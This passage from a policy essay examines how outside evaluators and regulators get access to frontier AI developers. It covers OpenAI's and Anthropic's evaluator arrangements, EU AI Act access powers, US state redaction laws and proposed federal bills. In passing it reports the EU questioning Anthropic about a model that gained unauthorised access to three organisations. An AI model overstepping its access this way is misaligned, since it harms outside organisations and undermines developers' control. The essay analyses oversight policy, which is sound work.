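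METR is Anthropic's other known embedded evaluator. In September, METR and Anthropic were discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funding. By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, which collected reactions from security companies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that METR's six researchers would have to read an employee's volume of documents while also designing their own tests, and he expected them to miss things. A developer could grant very broad access and still receive only a light examination if the evaluator's team is too small to use that access.

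AFP reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also dispute METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

### Whether this is employee-like access

OpenAI's critics compare the November terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalls asking colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" when watching outside auditors negotiate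 over small improvements in access.

Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like", though it calls the pilot a first step. It plans a more complete assessment of about eight weeks with OpenAI in early 2027.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards for access or reporting. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The agreements support her claim, because they cover raw chains of thought and unreleased checkpoints, which are among the things developers guard most closely.

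The lack of a standard explains why the first contracts differ, but not why they fall short of Altman's promise, because "employee-like" already implies a comparison. Not every employee can see everything, so the comparison must specify which employees. METR suggested a workable version in October, quoted in Mother Jones, in which evaluators would ideally have the code and infrastructure access of "an employee studying similar questions". By that measure, OpenAI can withhold its product plans from Apollo, but it needs a reason to withhold anything that its own researchers on deceptive behaviour can see.

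OpenAI's Slack probably contains many secrets unrelated to safety, as well as private messages and legal advice, so OpenAI is entitled to refuse unlimited access. But an employee who studies the same questions as Apollo can presumably read the channels where colleagues discuss monitoring failures. OpenAI could let the evaluator read those channels on company devices without taking a copy. A total ban is broader than it needs to be to protect the secrets, and it would keep evaluators from seeing informal warnings that rarely reach an official document.

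Evaluators have also proposed their own standards, including AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. This doesn't oblige OpenAI to improve those conditions, but it should make them easier to compare with another developer's.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on evaluators' independence. By mid-October, it had more than 200 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. It also says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

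Some of the new arrangements may not meet the condition about other business. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, Faculty would fail the condition, even with a fixed fee. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

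None of these conditions binds a developer. An evaluator can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't meet them, but the developer can then hire a less demanding evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

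## The European Union's power to demand access, and its confidentiality duty

OpenAI's assessors see only what their contracts allow, and if OpenAI refuses to show them more, they can only report the refusal. The European Commission, by contrast, can impose a fine. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers of models "with systemic risk", a category that roughly matches frontier models, have extra duties. The Commission supervises all general-purpose model developers through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

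### From a request for documents to a demand for weights

The European Commission would normally begin a demand under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a developer for the documentation the Act already requires the developer to keep, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to check compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer "shall supply the information requested". Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets.

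If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. For a model with systemic risk, it can also start an evaluation to investigate a risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, which gives the two sides a chance to agree on something less intrusive.

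The European Commission reads the vague phrase "further appropriate technical means" broadly. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules from July 2026, lets it ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state during use, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* had already reported that the draft rules covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

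This goes well beyond OpenAI's November agreements, because the Commission can require an employee's access by decision and set a deadline for it. The access must still be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission could hardly justify demanding the weights only to test whether a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

The decision must also specify the technical means and conditions of access, and a developer worried about theft can make its best argument about these terms. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy on a government server or an account on the developer's own machines. A copy would give state hackers a second target, while an account would only add a few people to those who can already reach the weights. The July rules permit either, provided that the developer's restrictions don't "materially impede" the evaluation.

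The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This protects the test questions, as the secure enclaves were meant to. But RUSI's task force recommended logging sessions as a defence against theft, because logs may help a developer notice that somebody is using a stolen login. The rule applies only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation, so the Commission could let the developer record who connected and how much data left the system, and forbid it only from recording the questions and replies.

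### Who may do the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before choosing one, it must consider the expert's contracts with the developer "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to consider those agreements even when appointing one of them to evaluate a rival's model. It could still appoint them, because such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule would have excluded many of the people who know how to do this work.

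The developer can send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, but it has no veto like the one OpenAI has over Transluce's staff. The experts must promise confidentiality. The Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss them if those arrangements lapse.

The July rules cover an expert's earlier contracts but impose no cooling-off period after the evaluation. An expert could examine one developer's training code and join a competitor the next week, bound only by a duty of secrecy. The Commission could add a waiting period to experts' terms of appointment, and developers would have good reason to ask for one.

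### What refusal costs

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can fine developers that fail to answer a request for information, give incomplete or misleading answers, or refuse access to a model. Article 101 of the Act caps these fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

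A developer that thinks its training methods are worth several billion might prefer to pay a fine. But the July rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and provisional grounds to find an infringement. A developer would find exclusion from the market much harder to treat as a business expense. However, the Commission can't use this power merely because a company has been slow to answer.

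### The duty on whoever receives the material

Article 78 requires recipients to protect trade secrets, "including source code", in the information they obtain through their work. The duty covers the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The only exceptions are those in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as whistle-blowing.

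The article also requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary", protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when they no longer need it. They can pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement.

These duties answer most of the objection about leaks to rivals, as far as law can. They do less to answer the objection about theft, because the AI Office might still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service even though the law requires it to have good security. The safest course for the Commission is to avoid holding the weights, which it can do by using its power to demand access on the developer's own servers.

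### How much each audience gets to see

Developers must also prepare some information before anyone sends a request. *Article 53* of the Act divides it by audience.

| Recipient | What the developer must provide | Protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model and the results | The developer hands it over; the recipients must keep it confidential |
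| Companies that build the model into their own products | Enough to understand what the model can and can't do, and to obey the Act themselves | The duty is "without prejudice" to trade secrets, but the developer must still meet a minimum list |
| The public | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on the Commission's template | No exception in the article itself, but the template asks for little detail |

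The middle row leaves the most room for argument. A company that makes a medical chatbot needs to know whether the model performs badly in Polish, and the developer couldn't plausibly call that a trade secret. The company doesn't need to know how the developer filtered its training data, but it may want to know whether the data included medical records. The developer might object that the answer would reveal a valuable source, and Article 53 doesn't settle whether the developer could refuse to answer for that reason.

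The public summary resembles the one xAI is fighting in California. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, doubt that the EU summary would expose many real secrets. Much training data comes from collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which any competitor can download. Margoni and King think a developer's method for choosing data, such as the instructions it gives its web crawler, is more likely to be secret, and the template doesn't cover this. A rival that tried to infer the method from the list of datasets would mostly be guessing, because many different methods could produce similar lists.

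They accept that some datasets qualify as trade secrets, such as medical images that a company paid experts to label and kept confidential. The template allows for this by requiring less detail about private data than about public data. Margoni and King think it allows too much secrecy, because a copyright holder may not learn enough from the summary to enforce its rights.

Independent evaluators don't appear in the table. Unless the Commission appoints them, Article 53 entitles them only to the public summary. Any further access has to come from the developer, which is why the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice matters.

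### The Code of Practice on evaluators and weights

The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to test those models internally and to have qualified outsiders test them too. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may provide this access through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply. They also promise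 not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

The same signatories agree to protect the weights against at least outside criminals and malicious insiders, and against any other attackers they expect. Measures include encrypting unreleased weights, restricting access to the people and software that need it, and limiting how much data can leave through any interface. This minimum level of protection is roughly RAND's Security Level 3, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a determined state.

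A developer's promises to secure its model and to give evaluators access can conflict. Evaluators increase the number of people inside the developer's defences, and output limits meant to slow down someone copying the model also slow down evaluators' tests. The Code mostly calls for access that is "adequate" or "appropriate", so a developer can cite its security promises as a reason to give evaluators less. The developer makes that decision first, and the AI Office can ask for an explanation later.

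For most work, the developer can keep both sets of promises by having evaluators test the model on the developer's servers under a data cap. The security promises also don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, so the developer of such a model can't use them to turn evaluators away.

### Can a developer refuse by claiming secrecy?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, Gauci argues that developers can use Article 78 to obstruct the regulator. In his view, regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", while for a company "the mere assertion of confidentiality often suffices". Authorities would have to litigate before they could see anything, and the Act has no procedure for resolving the dispute.

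Margoni and King think a claim of secrecy is for an authority to review. The developer must prove that the information is secret and that withholding it is necessary, and the authority decides and gives reasons. Margoni and King describe this as partly existing law and partly a proposal.

Both sides rely on the same judgment, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice delivered in February 2025. A woman who had failed an automated credit check asked the credit-scoring company how it had assessed her. The company refused to explain fully because it regarded its method as a trade secret. The Court held that the company had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interests against the company's and decide how much she could see. It also held that member states could not pass laws that always give trade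 secrets priority.

The text of the Act mostly supports Margoni and King on disclosure to the regulator. The European Commission's *Recital 167* describes confidentiality as covering what people "obtained in carrying out their tasks", so the duty begins after the developer has handed the material over and doesn't give the developer a reason to withhold it. The limit to "strictly necessary" data applies to what an authority may request, and *Article 78* lists effective "inspections, investigations or audits" among the interests that confidentiality must protect. *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned data protection law and an individual's rights, so it doesn't directly decide a case under the AI Act. But if a company must show its secrets to an authority so that one customer can understand a credit score, it would struggle to argue that the Commission can't see them when investigating a systemic risk.

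Gauci's argument about delay is stronger. A developer can dispute whether the information is "necessary" or whether white-box access is "appropriate", and neither word has a precise meaning. If the developer still refuses, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine, which the developer can challenge in court. Developers now release new models every few months, so even a secrecy claim that eventually fails could delay disclosure until it is no longer useful.

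The public summary is a harder case for Margoni and King's argument. The developer writes it and decides what to leave out, and the Act doesn't require the AI Office to check each omission before publication. Margoni and King want developers to file a confidential declaration for every secret they claim, with the details attached for the authority to verify. This would be an improvement, but the Act doesn't currently require it.

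Other EU cases suggest how such a review would go. In *Antea Polska* (2022), the Court of Justice held that public bodies must make a bidder justify any claim that part of its tender is secret. If the claim succeeds, they must still disclose the essential content in neutral terms as far as possible. Margoni and King also cite a survey of national rulings in which courts rejected claims that "all company information" was a trade secret. xAI lost in California for much the same reason.

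### When one developer's secrets are evidence against another

The July rules supply some of the procedure that Gauci found missing. They cover the stage after the Commission has obtained the documents and opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. If the evidence against developer A includes monitoring records from developer B, A's right to defend itself conflicts with B's wish to keep its records from a rival.

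A receives the documents that the Commission cites, with B's secrets removed. A's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but may not tell A what is in the removed passages. This is close to the "clean team" that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits. If one of these advisers takes a job with A or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it and assure the Commission that they no longer have the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers.

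B may have to justify each redaction and describe what it removed. If B misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects B's claim or finds an overriding reason to disclose, B has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives B some time to go to court.

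A developer can't keep something out of the file just by marking it "confidential". However, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents accepts that the developer's side may get access to them under these rules. This could deter an evaluator or a rival with useful evidence, who might prefer to wait for a formal request because it would at least show that they had no choice.

### The first requests

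The Commission used its powers within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One asked developers how they protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers in these matters and 29 August was a Saturday.

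The AI Office titled each request "Simple request for information". This may have confused some recipients, because companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, which come under a different part of the Act. But Article 91 requires companies to answer requests about general-purpose models, whatever the title.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the requests without naming the companies. In October, Arab48 wrote that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to answer. But while the names and replies stay confidential, a company can withhold an answer as a trade secret without the public finding out, so the public can't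 tell how often developers object.

More details about two of the recipients emerged in mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient. Had disclosure been only voluntary, the matter might have ended there. Before its powers began, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill, with uneven results. According to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to any discussion of access.

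Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that developers put on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. If the Act doesn't reach models that a company uses only internally, a developer could refuse to answer questions about them without mentioning trade secrets. The Commission would then have much weaker powers over the models that outsiders know least about than over models that customers can already test.

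## Redactions and audits in United States law

American states demand much less than the European Commission can, but some of their demands cover models that a company uses only internally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California and the EU differ more in how they treat secrets. The Commission receives a developer's material and must keep it confidential, whereas under SB 53 the developer removes secrets from its safety documents before anyone outside the company sees them.

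New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same redaction clause, New York in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be let in | Nobody | Nobody | An independent auditor every year, from 2028 |
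| What the developer may leave out of published documents | What it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | The same |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the auditor can check |
| The unredacted original | The developer keeps it for five years | The developer keeps it for five years | The developer keeps it for five years and shows it to the auditor |

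### Three states, one redaction clause

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and mitigate such risks and how they protect unreleased weights. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

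California already has a confidential channel for some information. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries about internal use, normally every three months, and reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Only staff who need to know may read the summaries, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the unredacted versions of what they publish through this channel.

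Developers have to report few kinds of incidents. They must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign state stole a model, the developer might not have to tell California until someone was hurt or killed. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger the reporting duty either.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act included a stronger check. It required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The developer also had to show that copy on request to the state's attorney general and homeland security division, according to a *Guide to the RAISE Act*. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment (MLex, 2026) that replaced the whole article (New York State Senate website).

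MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says developers will now send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of the attorney general, a change meant to match California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) both describe a redaction rule like California's. The change appears to have ended the attorney general's right to see the unredacted original. The amended act has a section on rulemaking, so the new office may be able to restore some of that access.

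Illinois goes further and requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted version of everything it publishes under the act. It may restrict note-taking and copying, make the auditor read the material on the developer's premises, and require confidentiality. The authors' lawyers who inspected OpenAI's training data worked under similar conditions.

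The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that contains the redaction clause. That should include checking whether each redaction was necessary. But because this is an audit of compliance, a developer could pass by fully following a weak safety framework. The act gives the auditor a right to materials but doesn't mention access to the model or interviews with staff.

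The developer must publish the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it, and send the same redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can also request access to the report, but only with redactions. A private firm that the developer pays can therefore read more than the attorney general who enforces the law. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes, though the act doesn't explain how.

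Illinois tries to keep auditors independent by barring a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbidding payment that depends on the audit's result. A developer can still replace an auditor who questioned its redactions with a more lenient one the next year.

### One withheld paragraph

In a hypothetical use of the clause, a developer drafts a paragraph for its transparency report stating that people with no training in biology completed seven of ten steps in a laboratory procedure with the model's help, and three without it. The developer adds that most of the improvement came after it trained the model on records of failed experiments bought from a particular drug company. It then withholds the whole paragraph as a trade secret.

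In California, the published report must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A line such as "One paragraph on biological capabilities removed to protect trade secrets" might be enough. The developer must also keep the unredacted original for five years.

SB 53 allows only redactions that are "necessary". The supplier's name could qualify, because a rival who knew it could buy the same records from that drug company. The test result is much harder to defend as a trade secret, because a rival couldn't learn how to build anything from it. The developer might argue instead that publishing the result would endanger the public by drawing attackers to the model, but it would then have to give public safety as the reason for the redaction. On a fair reading, the developer should publish the result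 and withhold the supplier's name.

However, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check a developer's redactions. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, though other people can complain to the attorney general. The suit would probably claim that the developer had failed to publish a "compliant document". SB 53 gives the attorney general no specific right to see the unredacted original and no procedure for contesting a redaction outside court. The attorney general might be able to get the original through general investigative powers, but would first need a reason for suspicion, and a one-line justification for a redaction is unlikely to provide one.

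Tips are most likely to come from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so this law would give an employee in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed more protection for writing to the attorney general than for talking to METR.

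The developer also has the easier option of not writing the paragraph at all. SB 53 requires only summaries, so the developer could write only that the model "somewhat improved novices' performance in one test" and would then have nothing to redact or justify. The summary could be very vague, but it couldn't claim that the test had found no improvement, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

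Under the same facts in Illinois in 2028, the auditor could read the whole paragraph and probably the test records behind it. If the auditor concluded that the developer had no good reason to withhold the result, the report would have to describe the withholding as a deviation from the act, provided the deviation was material. The developer would redact the report before the public saw it. Readers might learn that the auditor objected to a missing passage on biology, but not that the score was seven out of ten. The attorney general could then sue, but would start from the same redacted report. Because audits are annual, the report could come many months after the model's release, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

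### The trade secrets problem

Hattingh (2025) anticipated much of this in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, a Lawfare article about draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. It appeared two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53.

He lists weights, algorithms, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability as possible trade secrets. Much of this information is also relevant to safety. Suppose a developer invents a very efficient safety test that a rival could reproduce after hearing its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole description, and the public could not judge whether the test was any good.

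The secret in that example is genuine, but Hattingh also expects developers to redact information that is only arguably a trade secret, because they would rather not publish it for other reasons. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, so until then the developer's view prevails. xAI's claim in California, for example, failed at the first stage, when a judge examined it.

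He also worries that if states always let developers withhold trade secrets, developers may come to expect this, and that the expectation would help them argue that a later, stricter law takes their property.

He proposes two changes:

- Developers could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. They could still redact it on other grounds, such as national security.
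- Developers would submit their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer would have a chance to respond and suggest another way to disclose the information, and would then publish an updated version.

Both ideas have precedents. Hattingh notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government challenge a company's secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so. California already denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data under another statute.

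The final laws adopted neither change. In one respect they are weaker than the drafts Hattingh criticised, because every draft except California's would have let the attorney general request the unredacted document. In Illinois, the attorney general now gets a redacted audit report, and New York appears to have dropped the right to request the unredacted version. The Illinois auditor is a partial substitute, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes.

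Hattingh considers the public-interest exception the more important change, because it would affect what developers can expect from later laws. In the biology example, however, the right to challenge would help more. The test result was never a convincing trade secret, so the existing requirement that redactions be "necessary" would have been enough if someone with authority could have compared the two versions. The exception would matter more for the novel safety test, where the secret is real but the public still needs to know something about it.

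### The case for letting developers redact

Developers have good reason to want the first decision on what to redact, because publication can't be undone, whereas a developer can later publish a paragraph it wrongly withheld. This is a reason to keep the paragraph hidden during a dispute, but not to go without a dispute procedure, because an attorney general can read the original in confidence while deciding.

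A broad right to redact may also make the unredacted originals, which an auditor or a court may later read, more informative. Developers choose how much detail to put in their safety documents, and they might write less if they feared having to publish everything. This argument is much stronger in Illinois than in California, where five years may pass without any outsider reading the original.

Some redactions also protect the public. California's legislature found that releasing incident reports to the public could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." But developers can redact for public safety or cybersecurity even without the trade secret exemption, so protecting the public is not a reason to define trade secrets broadly.

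Some developers have supported these laws. Anthropic backed SB 53 before it passed, including the duty to share internal assessments in confidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Dario Amodei has since said, in a reply that thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic argued for a stronger version. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned that audits could expose sensitive systems, according to Particle News' brief summary, *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*. If that is right, two of the companies that would be audited were less worried about exposure than the trade groups were, perhaps partly because of Illinois's rules on note-taking and on-site review.

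### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal version in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress had not passed any law on frontier AI by mid-October.

The bill would require two kinds of outside review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor annually to check that it follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment by an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate,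 meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. It would probably need to see far more than an auditor who only checks whether the developer follows its framework.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and Commerce would set rules on reporting the organisation's sources of funding. Commerce would also have to create a secure way to submit assessment reports and a process for protecting the trade secrets in them.

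Developers could still redact what they publish. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the permitted grounds, including "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the state laws lack. A developer could use this ground to hide details of a filter that an attacker might exploit. Read broadly, it could also cover almost any description of a safeguard, even if the safeguard doesn't work.

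The bill offers a possible remedy for the overuse of redactions. Commerce could issue procedures for making them and set standards for the justifications developers must give, so a one-line explanation might no longer be enough. However, the bill does not require Commerce to use this power.

According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the bill would let developers keep sensitive material from the public while giving the regulator unredacted copies, and would exempt assessment reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The regulator could then see what developers had removed, which would correct the main weakness of the state laws. The bill would also treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

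In exchange, developers would face fewer state rules. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

### What Anthropic proposed to Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that withheld a document from its auditor wouldn't be breaking the law, though it might be breaking its promise.

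Politico revealed on 16 October that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Anthropic confirmed that it was sharing the draft, and a spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* said the bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent evaluation.

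The leaked Anthropic draft bill seems to give auditors more access than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose comments appear in thezvi's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the draft had better provisions on what auditors could see and would employ auditors on a continuing basis. But he thought the access clause was "a little undercooked" and had problems under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. A company may be entitled to object before it has to open its files to an auditor acting under government authority, so a workable law would probably need a procedure for hearing secrecy claims early.

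Bullock also objected that the government wouldn't license the auditors. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete to offer developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Auditors competing this way would have little reason to dispute a redaction or insist on seeing a document. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company was working on requirements for evaluators and considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". His reply appears in a second post by thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

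The value of better access also depends on who controls the evaluator's report. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it. An evaluator with a legal right to see everything, but who needs the developer's approval to publish, could warn the government of an imminent danger but be unable to tell the public about a less urgent one.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which cites Politico. Cimino said Anthropic planned to revise this part and wanted states to keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. As first drafted, though, either bill could displace Illinois's audits before they begin in 2028.

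## Telling a genuine objection from protection of market position

Most of the laws and contracts described so far let a developer withhold something as a secret, but few include a way to check the claim. A developer might make the claim because a rival would copy its work or because it doesn't want customers and regulators to look closely, and the redaction notice reads the same in both cases. Economists and lawyers have argued about this problem in other industries, and their work suggests some ways to tell the two motives apart.

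### How secrecy affects competition

An algorithm can cost millions of dollars to develop and almost nothing to copy. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (2025), Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan imagine a ride-hailing company whose employee downloads its algorithm for matching riders with drivers and leaves for a competitor. A company that expected this would have less reason to pay for developing the algorithm. Copyright doesn't cover methods, and US patents rarely cover a pure algorithm, so companies rely on trade secret law instead.

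Trade secret law also encourages sharing, because a company that can sue people who betray its confidence has less need to hide its work from staff and business partners. Since the law exists partly to make confidential access safe, a developer can't fairly refuse such access by citing trade secrecy alone.

Trade secret protection stops rivals from using the secret to make better products, or from studying it as they could a published patent. Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, favours weakening this protection to help both competition and innovation. Gurumurthy, Sen and Rielli, in *Private Algorithms And Public Interest*, argue that large digital companies stifle innovation by keeping the data behind AI to themselves. Natalie Ram, as summarised in Written Description (2017), thinks criminal-justice technology would develop efficiently without trade secrecy. That seems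 less likely for frontier models, which cost far more to develop.

Secrecy can also stop customers from judging what they buy. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* warns that makers of forensic software can use secrecy to hide a poor product, leaving police and prosecutors to rely "more on ad copy than science".

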